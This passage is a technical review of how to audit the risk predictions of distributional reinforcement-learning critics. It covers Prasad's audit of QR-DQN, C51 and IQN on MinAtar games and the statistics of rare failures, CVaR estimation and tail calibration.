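Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly. Because distances can't be negative, the measured distance is positive on average even though the true distance is zero. If an outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, two samples of 100 have an average $W_1$ of about 0.056. This noise floor shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of each sample, so it is about 0.0056 for two samples of 10,000.

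Prasad's second audit mistook sampling noise for real differences in risk. He used 200 rollouts per action and counted any measured difference above 0.05 as real. Two-thirds of the critics' predictions passed this test, all because of noise. In one high-variance Breakout state, two sets of 200 rollouts of the same action differed by 0.07 on average, and by more than 0.22 in one comparison out of twenty. With 2,000 rollouts per set, these figures should fall to about 0.02 and 0.07.

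A permutation test measures the noise floor directly. In its standard form, the auditor pools the two samples, shuffles them, deals them into two new groups and computes the distance again. After $B$ shuffles, of which $b$ gave a distance at least as large as the original one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

A small p-value means that shuffled data rarely produce a distance this large. Prasad's version randomly splits one action's rollouts in half 200 times and compares the two halves each time. Each half has only 1,000 rollouts, so the estimated noise floor is somewhat too high, which makes the test less likely to report a difference.

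Even a perfect prediction of the return distribution will be some distance from a finite sample of returns. To estimate how large that distance should be if the prediction is correct, an auditor can draw samples of the same size from the predicted distribution and measure their distance from it.

### A measure of predicted risk trade-offs

Prasad wanted to test the predictions that would change a cautious user's decision. A cautious user and a user who looks at the mean alone can choose differently between two actions only when each action is better at some quantiles.

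For the two actions with the highest predicted means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, he computes the excess Wasserstein gap

$$\Delta_x = W_1(Z_1,Z_2) - |\mu_1-\mu_2|$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two return distributions. Suppose action A always returns 5, and action B returns 2 or 10 with equal probability. The distance is $(3+5)/2 = 4$ and the means differ by 1, so the excess is 3. B has the higher mean, but A has the better worst half. If B returned 7 or 10 instead, it would be better throughout, the distance would equal the difference in means, and the excess would be 0.

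The general result follows from the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. Let $P$ be the area where the first curve is higher and $M$ the area where the second is. Then $W_1 = P + M$ and the difference in means is $|P - M|$, so

$$\Delta_x = P + M - |P-M| = 2\min(P,M)$$

The excess is zero exactly when one of the areas is zero, meaning one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. Prasad calls a predicted excess above zero a risk claim.

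The measure doesn't detect errors that the two distributions share. If a critic misses the same 5 percent chance of disaster after both actions, it can have an excess of zero and pass. The audit therefore tests the critic's estimate of the relative risk of two actions, and it can't show that the estimate of either action's absolute risk is right.

### The design of the audit

The audit covered 33 training runs on three MinAtar games, Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Each game had five runs with QR-DQN, three with C51 and three with IQN. In each run, Prasad tested 49 states from the seven bands of predicted excess and sampled 2,000 returns for each of the two actions.

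He confirmed a claim when the excess between the sampled returns was larger than noise could explain under the permutation test. He refuted one when the critic's excess was above the 97.5th percentile of the excesses computed from 500 statistical-bootstrap samples of the returns. The noise floor inflates the sampled excess, which makes refutation harder.

A refuted claim is too large, but a smaller trade-off may still exist. The audit can also leave small or uncertain claims neither confirmed nor refuted. In one of Prasad's control experiments, described below, it confirmed the claims at all 93 states with the largest gambles and also refuted four of them, although he writes that no claim can be both confirmed and refuted.

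Testing hundreds of states requires another correction. With 245 QR-DQN states per game, a 5 percent significance level would yield about 12 false confirmations even if no trade-off existed. Prasad used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false results among those accepted, here to 10 percent. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

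$$p_{(k)} \le 0.10\,\frac{k}{m}$$

and accepts the $k$ smallest.

### Mostly refuted, almost never confirmed

The table shows the share of refuted claims among the 2 percent of states with the highest predicted excess. The share among all other audited states is in brackets.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% (20%) | 84% (15%) | 66% (5%) |
| C51 | 81% (10%) | 95% (16%) | 57% (5%) |
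| IQN | 64% (7%) | 79% (7%) | 40% (8%) |

After correction for multiple testing, the audit confirmed no claims in these nine groups. The correlation between predicted and sampled excess was between −0.11 and 0.08.

The clearest errors occurred in Breakout after the agent had lost the ball. All 2,000 futures then had the same return, but the QR-DQN critics predicted wide distributions that crossed each other, with an excess of up to 0.44. These states made up 14 of the 70 top-ranked in Breakout. Hidden information can't explain these errors, and the refutation rate stayed high in states where the observation largely determined the outcomes.

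The zero confirmations are weaker evidence than they seem. With 200 random splits, the smallest possible p-value is $1/201$, or about 0.005, if Prasad used the standard formula. For 245 tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule then confirms nothing unless at least 13 states reach this minimum, so up to a dozen real trade-offs per game could have gone unconfirmed. His other counts are consistent with his having used that formula. With 49 tests, the rule needs three such states, and when he analysed the QR-DQN runs separately, the only three runs with any confirmations had exactly three each. With about 2,450 splits per state, a single state with a strong result could be confirmed on its own.

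### Ranking by size selects errors

Part of the contrast between the top-ranked states and the rest would appear with any noisy critic. Suppose no state contains a trade-off, and the predicted excess is the absolute value of a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average prediction over 2,000 states is then 0.04, but the 40 largest average 0.13. A user who looks up the states where a critic predicts the greatest risk trade-off will therefore see its largest errors first. The same selection effect occurs when choosing the action with the highest estimate, which favors overestimates.

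The refutation test adds to the contrast because it can't refute small claims. If the sampled returns are compatible with any excess up to 0.07, the test won't refute a prediction of 0.03, whether or not it is true. The low rates in the brackets therefore don't show that the smaller claims are accurate.

To account for both effects, Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN run's claims among its audited states and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. In the top bands, 81 percent of the shuffled claims were refuted, compared with 79 percent of the real ones. He concludes that the placement of the critics' strongest claims is no better than chance.

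However, if almost no state in these games contains a trade-off, even a critic that could recognise real trade-offs would look no better than chance. The near-zero correlations have the same weakness. Prasad accepts that such trade-offs may be rare in MinAtar and that this partly explains the lack of confirmations. The refutations don't depend on how common trade-offs are, because a critic that predicts a large trade-off where none exists is wrong either way.

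### A game with known risks

Prasad built RiskyGrid to test whether the audit could have confirmed anything. RiskyGrid is a corridor of ten steps. At each step, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble with an equal chance of $0.5+g$ or $0.5-g$. The agent can see $g$, which ranges from 0 to 2. Both choices have the same mean reward, so when $g > 0$ they differ only in risk, and by a known amount.

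The audit of QR-DQN agents confirmed 143 of 147 states, and the other four had $g = 0$. Predicted and sampled excess correlated at 0.92. In a second version with gambles of only 0.05 to 0.4, the audit confirmed 96 to 100 percent of the real trade-offs at every size, and the correlation was 0.89.

The critics detected the risks but underestimated them. For gambles of 0.4, the sampled excess averaged 0.35 and the predicted excess averaged 0.165. For gambles of 0.05, the averages were 0.045 and 0.014. A planner that weighed predicted risk against reward would therefore accept too much risk, even though it would rank the gambles correctly.

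RiskyGrid shows that the audit can confirm trade-offs and that QR-DQN can learn them, but it is an easy test. The observation includes the size of each gamble, and the coin flip happens immediately, while in MinAtar a risk may depend on a long chain of moves. Nearly every audited state in RiskyGrid also contains a trade-off, which makes the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold easy to pass. To show that the audit could find a handful of real trade-offs among 245 states, Prasad would need a control where trade-offs are equally rare.

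### Acting on the predicted risk

A predicted distribution can be wrong in detail and still lead to good decisions. Prasad compared choosing the safer of two actions by better predicted $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ with choosing it by higher predicted mean. He used top-ranked states where the rollouts showed a clear difference in true CVaR between the two actions. The table gives the share of states in which each method found the safer action.

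| Algorithm | Breakout, CVaR / mean | Seaquest, CVaR / mean | Asterix, CVaR / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 81% / 44% | 34% / 63% | 52% / 48% |
| C51 | 65% / 71% | 28% / 56% | 36% / 57% |
| IQN | 79% / 42% | 51% / 49% | 47% / 73% |

In Breakout, QR-DQN's predicted CVaR lowered the average regret, the true CVaR lost compared with the best choice, from 1.36 to 0.20. In Seaquest, it raised regret from 0.30 to 0.65 and was worse than a coin flip. C51's predicted CVaR did worse than its mean in all three games.

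The samples are small, with 27 to 35 states per game for QR-DQN and 14 to 18 for C51. The Seaquest result has a p-value of 0.045, which means little among so many comparisons. When Prasad repeated the test with the worst quarter of outcomes instead of the worst tenth, the p-value was 0.0008, which is much harder to dismiss. However, the test treats states from the same agent as independent.

A critic whose predicted risk trade-offs have been refuted may still rank actions correctly by CVaR if all of one action's returns are higher than the other's. But anyone deploying such a critic would have to sample returns to know whether the game resembles Breakout or Seaquest.

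### Where the false risk comes from

More training didn't remove the false claims. In Breakout, 81 percent of QR-DQN's strongest claims were refuted after 500,000 steps and 83 percent after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 runs, final score and refutation rate were practically uncorrelated.

QR-DQN agents that differed only in their random seed also made different false predictions. When Prasad gave one agent's top-ranked state to the other agents trained on the same game, their critics typically predicted about 4 percent of the original excess. If the risk came from the game itself, all the critics should have predicted it. This agrees with Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019), who found that quantile critics mix randomness in the environment with uncertainty from limited data.

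All three algorithms have the problem even though they represent distributions differently, so Prasad attributes it to something they share, bootstrapped targets from a policy that keeps changing. This explanation is plausible but untested, because he didn't train a comparable MinAtar critic on complete sampled returns from the start. He did fine-tune trained QR-DQN critics on sampled returns from some of the audited states. On the remaining states, the average $W_1$ distance from the sampled returns fell from 2.13 to 1.12, but the share of refuted claims rose from 25 to 33 percent. Fine-tuning improved the individual distributions but not the predicted difference between the two actions, perhaps because each critic had only about 24 states to learn from.

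### Three attempted repairs

Prasad first trained QR-DQN agents to choose actions by the CVaR of their own predictions. The audit refuted 88 to 98 percent of the strongest claims and confirmed none. This is a weak test of risk-sensitive training in general, because the agents reapply CVaR at every step, which Moghimi and Ku argue can make estimates either too optimistic or too cautious. Prasad didn't audit agents that use their alternative, which sets one risk preference for the entire episode and makes an agent more cautious after a lucky start.

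The second repair averaged the quantiles of five QR-DQN critics that learned from the same stored experience. The refutation rate was 81 percent in Breakout, 98 percent in Seaquest and 57 percent in Asterix, compared with 95, 100 and 95 percent for a single critic. Averaging removes some of the false risk because separate critics make different errors. It also produced eight confirmed trade-offs in Breakout, the smallest nonzero number that 200 splits could confirm among 147 states. With slightly fewer real trade-offs, the count might have been zero.

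The third repair was recalibration. Prasad used isotonic regression to fit a map from predicted excess to sampled excess on some states, then tested the map on others.

| Game | Refuted before | Refuted after | Size of claims kept | Real trade-offs still predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 82% | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Seaquest | 82% | 37% | 18% | 0% |
| Asterix | 65% | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| RiskyGrid | 0% | 0% | 134% | 99% |
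| RiskyGrid, small gambles | 0% | 6% | 211% | 98% |

Recalibration enlarged the understated claims in RiskyGrid and preserved the real trade-offs, but in MinAtar it reduced the refutation rate only by shrinking the claims to almost nothing. Prasad concludes that the MinAtar critics lack information about risk, because a monotone map could have corrected their predictions if their order had been right and only their scale wrong.

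The conclusion is sound for anyone who wants to use these particular predictions, since no rescaling makes them useful, but it goes too far as a statement about what the critics can learn. If MinAtar contains almost no trade-offs, shrinking every predicted trade-off towards zero is the right correction, even for a critic with excellent information about risk. Breakout's useful CVaR choices also suggest that the critics have some information about bad outcomes. Adding a few gambles of known size to a MinAtar game would show whether the critics fail to predict real trade-offs or predict them along with false ones.

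### How far the findings extend

Prasad also audited two pretrained QR-DQN agents on full-size Atari games, using 1,000 rollouts per action. In Breakout, the audit refuted all 14 of the strongest claims, which averaged 0.184 against a sampled excess of 0.000. In Seaquest, it refuted only two of 14. Those claims averaged 0.021, below the noise floor of about 0.03, so most were too small to refute.

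The audit used sticky actions, meaning that the game repeated the previous action at random with a probability of 25 percent. Neither agent had trained with them, so both had learned in a nearly deterministic game, and the spread of their predictions could not have come from the randomness in the audit. This result shows that false risk also appears in a large, well-trained network, but it doesn't show what such a network would learn in a random environment. Prasad tried to train agents with sticky actions but left them out because they didn't reach competitive scores on his budget.

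The results come from a single-author preprint, and no independent replication is known. Prasad has released the code, the trained agents and the raw returns, so others can check the analysis without new rollouts. The main audit covers three small games and three algorithms that choose among a few discrete actions. It doesn't cover continuous robot control, critics trained only on recorded data, or language models.

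### Methods that aim for better distributions

Prasad's audit hasn't tested other methods that try to correct a critic's distribution or its uncertainty. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) adds conformal calibration to QR-DQN-type agents. Conformal methods measure how far held-out outcomes fall outside a predicted interval and widen the interval until it covers the target share of outcomes. The coverage guarantee usually holds on average over cases like those used for the adjustment. The intervals for two actions can both have the right coverage while the predicted difference between the actions, which determines the agent's choice, is wrong.

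Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023) argue that the projection step strongly affects how a network generalises to new states. They combine critics with different projections and use the critics' disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This may help identify unfamiliar states, but it doesn't make the predicted returns correct.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a model to predict quantiles of a language model's eventual success from a partly written answer. During training, it computes coverage on a held-out set and keeps the version whose coverage curve is closest to the ideal. An auditor would need a third set of answers, because the held-out set was already used to choose the model.

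The tails of a language-model critic's predicted return distribution may also be wrong by design. In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) train a critic with quantile outputs to cope with noisy rewards. One term of their loss penalises the lower tail only when it is more spread out than the training target, and the upper tail only when it is less spread out. The method raised average accuracy in customer dialogues from 85.2 percent with PPO to 86.8 percent. That gain is not evidence that the low quantiles match the frequency of bad answers, and a safety monitor that used them as a forecast could underestimate how bad the worst answers are.

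## Rare, severe outcomes: what a finite sample can show

A disaster that happens once in 10,000 rollouts has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 2,000. If it doesn't appear, a critic that leaves it out will match the sample at least as well as one that predicts it correctly. How much an auditor can still conclude depends on the number of rollouts and the question being asked.

### Bounds on the failure probability

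Suppose the true failure probability is $p$ and the auditor runs $n$ independent rollouts without a failure. The chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can rule out every $p$ for which this chance is below 5 percent, so the largest value that remains is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 20 rollouts contain no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 14 percent. With 2,000 failure-free rollouts, it is 0.15 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$ for $n$ such rollouts.

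If $k$ rollouts fail, the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The upper bound is the failure probability at which a sample of size $n$ would contain $k$ or fewer failures 5 percent of the time, and the lower bound is the probability at which it would contain $k$ or more failures 5 percent of the time. When failures are rare, both bounds are close to a constant divided by $n$.

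| Failures observed | Lower 95% bound | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $3.0/n$ |
| 1 | $0.05/n$ | $4.7/n$ |
| 2 | $0.36/n$ | $6.3/n$ |
| 5 | $2.0/n$ | $10.5/n$ |
| 10 | $5.4/n$ | $17.0/n$ |

If the rollouts come from many different states, the bounds apply to the average failure probability of those states. One failure-free rollout from each of 3,000 randomly chosen states bounds the average at 0.1 percent, but one state in a thousand could still fail every time.

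### A claim that is wrong by a factor of ten

Suppose a critic predicts a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for a state where the true probability is 1 in 1,000, and an auditor runs 3,000 rollouts from that state. If the critic were right, the expected number of failures would be 0.3 and the chance of at least one would be 26 percent, so a single failure is weak evidence against the prediction. The chance of two or more would be only 3.7 percent, so two failures are enough to reject the prediction at the 5 percent level.

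At the true rate, the expected number of failures is 3, and about 80 percent of such audits have two or more. With 1,000 rollouts, the auditor would still need at least two failures but would see that many only 26 percent of the time.

The auditor has to fix the number of rollouts in advance. Someone who keeps adding rollouts until the count looks significant will refute correct critics more than 5 percent of the time.

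Confirming the claim is much harder than refuting it. To show that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 rollouts without a failure. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, as the critic predicts, a sample of that size will contain three failures on average, and the critic will pass only 5 percent of the time. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, it will pass 74 percent of the time.

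A looser claim, that the failure rate is below 2 in 10,000, is more practical to test. Seeing 12 or fewer failures in 100,000 rollouts rules out a rate that high, and a state with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 12 or fewer 79 percent of the time. So 3,000 rollouts give a good chance of catching a tenfold error, but it takes around 100,000 to show that a correct prediction is not too low by a factor of two.

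### The error of a sampled CVaR

Counting failures ignores how bad they are. CVaR accounts for severity, but estimating it from samples uses very few of the rollouts. The usual estimate averages the highest $\alpha n$ of $n$ sampled costs. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, point out that this average becomes volatile when the tail contains few observations.

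The size of the error follows from writing the estimate as

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha = \hat q + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(X_i-\hat q,\,0)$$

where $X_i$ is the cost of rollout $i$ and $\hat q$ is the estimated cost that a share $\alpha$ of rollouts exceed. Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the excess above the true $q$ among the worst outcomes. A rollout contributes zero with probability $1-\alpha$ and an excess otherwise, so the variance of its contribution is $\alpha(s^2 + (1-\alpha)m^2)$. Dividing by $\alpha^2 n$ and taking the square root gives, for large samples of continuous costs,

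$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + (1-\alpha)m^2}{\alpha n}}$$

The denominator is the number of rollouts in the tail, which is 20 for 2,000 rollouts and $\alpha = 0.01$. If the tail is heavy, meaning that the chance of exceeding a given cost falls slowly as that cost rises, $s$ and $m$ also grow as $\alpha$ shrinks. The table gives the standard error as a share of the true CVaR for 2,000 rollouts. The chance of a cost above $x$ is $e^{-x}$ in the light-tailed case and $(1+0.4x)^{-2.5}$ in the heavy-tailed case.

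| Worst fraction $\alpha$ | Rollouts in the tail | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 3% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 6% | 24% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 13% | 72% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula is unreliable with two rollouts in the tail.

A CVaR estimate can also fail when the only bad outcome is a rare disaster. The earlier policy, which earns 100 in 99.5 percent of runs and loses 10,000 in the rest, has a true $\text{CVaR}_{0.01}$ of −4,950. With 200 rollouts, the estimate is the average of the two worst returns. It is 100 if the sample contains no disaster (37 percent of the time), −4,950 if it contains one (37 percent) and −10,000 if it contains more (26 percent). The statistical bootstrap, which Troop and colleagues suggest for confidence intervals around a sampled CVaR, again gives an interval of zero width if the sample contains no disaster.

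Formal guarantees depend on the same count of tail observations. For outcomes between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a limit on how far the true CVaR can exceed the sampled one. This limit depends on $n$ only through the product $\alpha n$. If the true $\text{CVaR}_{0.01}$ of a cost is 0.5, the limit at 95 percent confidence is 0.74 with 2,000 rollouts, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 0.5. With 200,000 rollouts, the limit is about 0.06. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) bounds the error by $1/\alpha$ times the largest error in a family of ordinary averages.

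Costs without a known maximum need a further assumption. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) bounds the error of an estimated quantile without restricting the tail, but its bound for CVaR requires a light tail. For heavy tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) uses an estimate that leaves out costs above a set limit. This makes the estimate more stable, but the omitted costs are the largest ones.

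### Tails that proper scoring rules can miss

A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution has the lowest possible average score. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish between distributions with different tails. This limit applies to the CRPS, which is proper and seems a natural way to rank critics, perhaps with extra weight on bad outcomes.

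Let $G$ be the true distribution and $F$ one with a heavier tail, so that the probability of exceeding $x$ under $G$, divided by that under $F$, goes to zero for extreme $x$. (A higher maximum also counts as a heavier tail.) Now consider a forecast that mixes a little of $F$ into the truth:

$$F_\lambda = \lambda F + (1-\lambda)G$$

However small $\lambda$ is, the forecast's probability of exceeding $x$ eventually becomes arbitrarily many times larger than the true one. But if $\bar S(A,B)$ is the average score of forecast $A$ when $B$ is true, then

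$$\left|\bar S(F_\lambda,G)-\bar S(G,G)\right| \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left(\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\right)$$

The bracket on the right doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so the difference in score shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ does. The proof uses only the definition of a proper score and the fact that the average score under a mixture is the same mixture of the average scores under its components.

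Suppose the true probability of a cost above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, and we mix in 0.1 percent of a distribution where that probability is $(1+x)^{-2}$. The mixture gives a cost above 30 a probability of about 1 in a million, while the true probability is 1 in 10 trillion. Yet the mixture's average CRPS is only about 0.00000003 higher than the true distribution's 0.5.

In that case the forecast's tail is too heavy, but a safety auditor worries more about a tail that is too light. The CRPS penalizes both errors equally, because the gap in score between two distributions stays the same if the forecast and the truth swap places. If the mixture were the true distribution, a critic that predicted $e^{-x}$ would score worse by the same negligible amount, yet it would understate the probability of a cost above 30 by a factor of about 11 million.

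Brehmer and Strokorb prove the same for a class of tail properties that includes the largest possible outcome. For example, if the true maximum loss is 10, a forecast that adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss of 10,000 makes the maximum a thousand times larger but hardly changes the score.

The theorem assumes that average scores are finite and that mixtures of allowed forecasts are also allowed. Under these conditions, for any margin, however small, some forecast with the wrong tail has an average score within that margin of the truth's. Other forecasts with the wrong tail may score badly, and none can beat the truth on average, by the definition of a proper score. Under a strictly proper rule, where only the truth reaches the minimum average score, enough rollouts would expose any one wrong forecast, but no fixed number is enough for every wrong forecast. The result is less of a concern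 for CVaR. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles and CVaR are less extreme properties, and that a suitable score can assess CVaR jointly with the matching quantile.

Combining several proper scoring rules doesn't give a useful ranking of forecasts by their tails, even though a forecast that slips past one rule may fail another. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) considers collections of rules that always contain one separating the truth $G$ from any heavier-tailed forecast by at least some fixed amount. It proves that if a heavier-tailed distribution were the truth and $G$ the forecast, such a collection's penalties for $G$ would have no upper limit. All positive multiples of the CRPS form such a collection. Some multiple makes any error look large, so the collection can't show which of two imperfect critics is closer to the truth. The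 theorem doesn't rule out checks of a forecast at particular thresholds.

### Why accidents alone are a bad test set

Testing critics only on runs that ended in disaster, as an auditor worried about disasters might, favors critics that overestimate risk. Suppose 10,000 states each have a true failure probability of 1 percent, and one rollout from each produces 100 failures. On those 100 runs, a critic that correctly predicted 0.01 everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.98, while one that predicted 0.9 everywhere has an error of 0.01. Over all 10,000 runs, the correct critic's error is 0.0099 and the other's is 0.80.

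*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same effect with outcomes on a continuous scale. In its simulation, the outcome is the sum of a predictable part (variance 1/3) and noise (variance 2/3). One forecaster knows the predictable part, a second always predicts the overall mean of 0, and a third adds 2.5 to the first one's forecast.

| Forecast | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, largest 5% |
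|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Predictable part plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The exaggerated forecast, which is the worst overall, scores best when only the largest outcomes are counted. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, because upward noise accounts for much of the size of most large outcomes. The best possible forecast is then too low by 1.33 on average, while the exaggerated one is too high by only 1.17. If the noise is small, the best possible forecast also scores best on the extreme outcomes. The problem is therefore most serious for accidents that depend largely on chance.

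*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how forecasters who expect to be evaluated only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of those events, since nobody checks the false alarms. A team that selects critics by how strongly they warned before past crashes would similarly push its training procedure toward critics that overestimate the probability of a crash.

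Sorting cases by the prediction is safe, as in a reliability curve, because a correct forecast remains correct within each group. Another solution is to put the emphasis inside the score. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\big(F(x)-\mathbb{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2dx$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $w(x)$ can be 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. Every run still counts, including those with ordinary outcomes, so a critic that predicts disasters everywhere pays for its false alarms. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the full predicted distributions scored 0.018, 0.019 and 0.575 in the order of the table. The weighted score exposes the exaggeration but barely separates the informed forecast from the uninformed one. In their first significance tests, weighted scores also had no clear advantage over unweighted ones, and the threshold-weighted CRPS is still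 subject to Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as forecast, and whether those that do are as severe as forecast, rather than reducing the tail to a single score.

Suppose the auditor has $n$ rollouts with costs $y_i$ and predicted cumulative distributions $F_i$. Let $N_t$ be the number of rollouts that cost more than a threshold $t$. The occurrence ratio is

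$$\frac{N_t}{\sum_{i}\big[1-F_i(t)\big]}$$

If the critic's predicted probabilities add up to 20 exceedances and 60 occur, the ratio is 3 and the critic underestimates the frequency of high costs. For the severity, the auditor takes each run above the threshold and computes

$$z_i = \frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}$$

This is the probability integral transform applied to the part of the predicted distribution above $t$, so the $z_i$ should again be spread evenly. If they cluster near 1, the excesses are larger than predicted.

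The definition of tail calibration combines the two parts. If $Z^{(t)}$ is the random version of $z_i$ and $Y$ the outcome, a forecast is probabilistically tail calibrated if, for every $u$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{P(Z^{(t)} \le u,\; Y>t)}{\mathbb{E}[1-F(t)]} \to u$$

as $t$ approaches the largest possible outcome. The main diagnostic plot shows the sample version of the left side against $u$, with one curve per threshold. The curves of a tail-calibrated forecast approach the diagonal as the threshold rises, and the height of each curve at $u=1$ is the occurrence ratio. Separate plots of that ratio and of the $z_i$ show which part is wrong. The check avoids the forecaster's dilemma because the denominator includes every forecast, so exaggerated probabilities push the ratio below 1.

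The paper tests the method on 81,548 one-day forecasts of rain and snow from 112 European weather stations. Two of the forecasting methods applied the same statistical correction to a weather model, but one used a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows heavier tails. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1 percent better, but its tail was too light. It failed the tests of both occurrence and severity at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, with p-values of practically zero.

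The extreme value version did much better but not perfectly. At thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, its p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence. The tests treat all forecasts as independent, but nearby stations often record the same storm, so the small p-values probably overstate the evidence against this version.

The raw weather model produces 51 simulated outcomes and assigns zero probability to exceeding any threshold above all of them. A QR-DQN critic with 51 quantiles likewise assigns zero probability to exceeding any threshold above its highest quantile. If even one cost exceeds a threshold to which the critic assigned zero probability in every state, the occurrence ratio is infinite.

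The definition describes a limit that no sample reaches, so the auditor checks the highest thresholds that still leave enough exceedances. The binomial bounds apply there too. With three observed exceedances, the 90 percent interval for the expected number runs from 0.8 to 7.8, which is too wide for an occurrence ratio to reveal a moderate error. Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't require resolution, so a forecast that always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes passes. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the plots within groups of similar cases, though each group then needs exceedances of its own.

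### Extrapolating from moderately bad outcomes

If the worst outcomes are missing from the sample, extreme value theory can estimate them from outcomes that are bad but not yet extreme. The auditor picks a high threshold $u$ and looks at how far costs exceed it. For a broad class of distributions, the excess above a sufficiently high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, under which an excess is larger than $y$ with probability

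$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

If a share $p_u$ of the rollouts exceed $u$, the estimated cost that a smaller share $\alpha$ exceed, and the CVaR beyond it, are

$$\hat q = u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{p_u}\right)^{-\xi}-1\right], \qquad \widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha = \hat q+\frac{\sigma+\xi(\hat q-u)}{1-\xi}$$

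Suppose 100 of 2,000 rollouts have a cost above 10, and the fit gives $\sigma = 2$ and $\xi = 0.2$. The estimated $\text{CVaR}_{0.001}$ is then 27.3. This estimate uses all 100 of those rollouts, instead of only the two worst that a plain average would use.

The CVaR estimate is sensitive to the shape parameter $\xi$. With 100 excesses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.12. If $\sigma$ stays at 2, the CVaR is 19.8 for $\xi = 0$ and 44.8 for $\xi = 0.4$. Errors in $\xi$ and $\sigma$ partly offset each other, so the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. As $\xi$ approaches 1, the estimate grows without bound because its denominator, $1-\xi$, approaches zero.

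Troop and colleagues compared this method with the plain average for the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes, in 1,000 simulations of up to 5,000 samples each. They discarded any threshold that gave a shape parameter above 0.9. In most settings, extrapolation was less accurate and less stable in small samples but became better as the sample grew. It was also biased for two common distributions, the lognormal and the Weibull, because their tails only approximate the generalized Pareto form. A threshold that is too low risks high bias, according to *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024), while a high threshold leaves few excesses to fit.

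A worse failure occurs when disasters have a different cause from the moderately bad outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot's delays cost 1 on average with an exponential tail, and one run in 10,000 ends in a crash that costs 10,000. A sample of 2,000 rollouts has an 82 percent chance of containing no crash. If it contains none, the fit describes the delays accurately but gives a $\text{CVaR}_{0.001}$ of about 8, when the true value is about 1,007. No goodness-of-fit test can be expected to catch this, because the sampled excesses do have the assumed form. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) note in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* that, in general, a fit that passes the test may still be wrong.

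Researchers have built the same idea into critics. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fits a generalized Pareto tail to the predicted distribution of action values, and *EX-DRL* (2024) adds one to a quantile critic for hedging (trading to offset possible financial losses). Pérez Mendoza and Godin instead train hedging policies on the extrapolated CVaR. These policies lost less in extreme scenarios than policies trained on the plain estimate, and behaved similarly in normal conditions. The extrapolated tail can still be inaccurate even if it leads to better decisions, and an auditor who checked such a critic against another generalized Pareto fit could repeat its error.

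### Making failures more common in the simulator

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for the change. If $P$ is the normal distribution of rollouts and $Q$ the altered one, the estimated failure probability is

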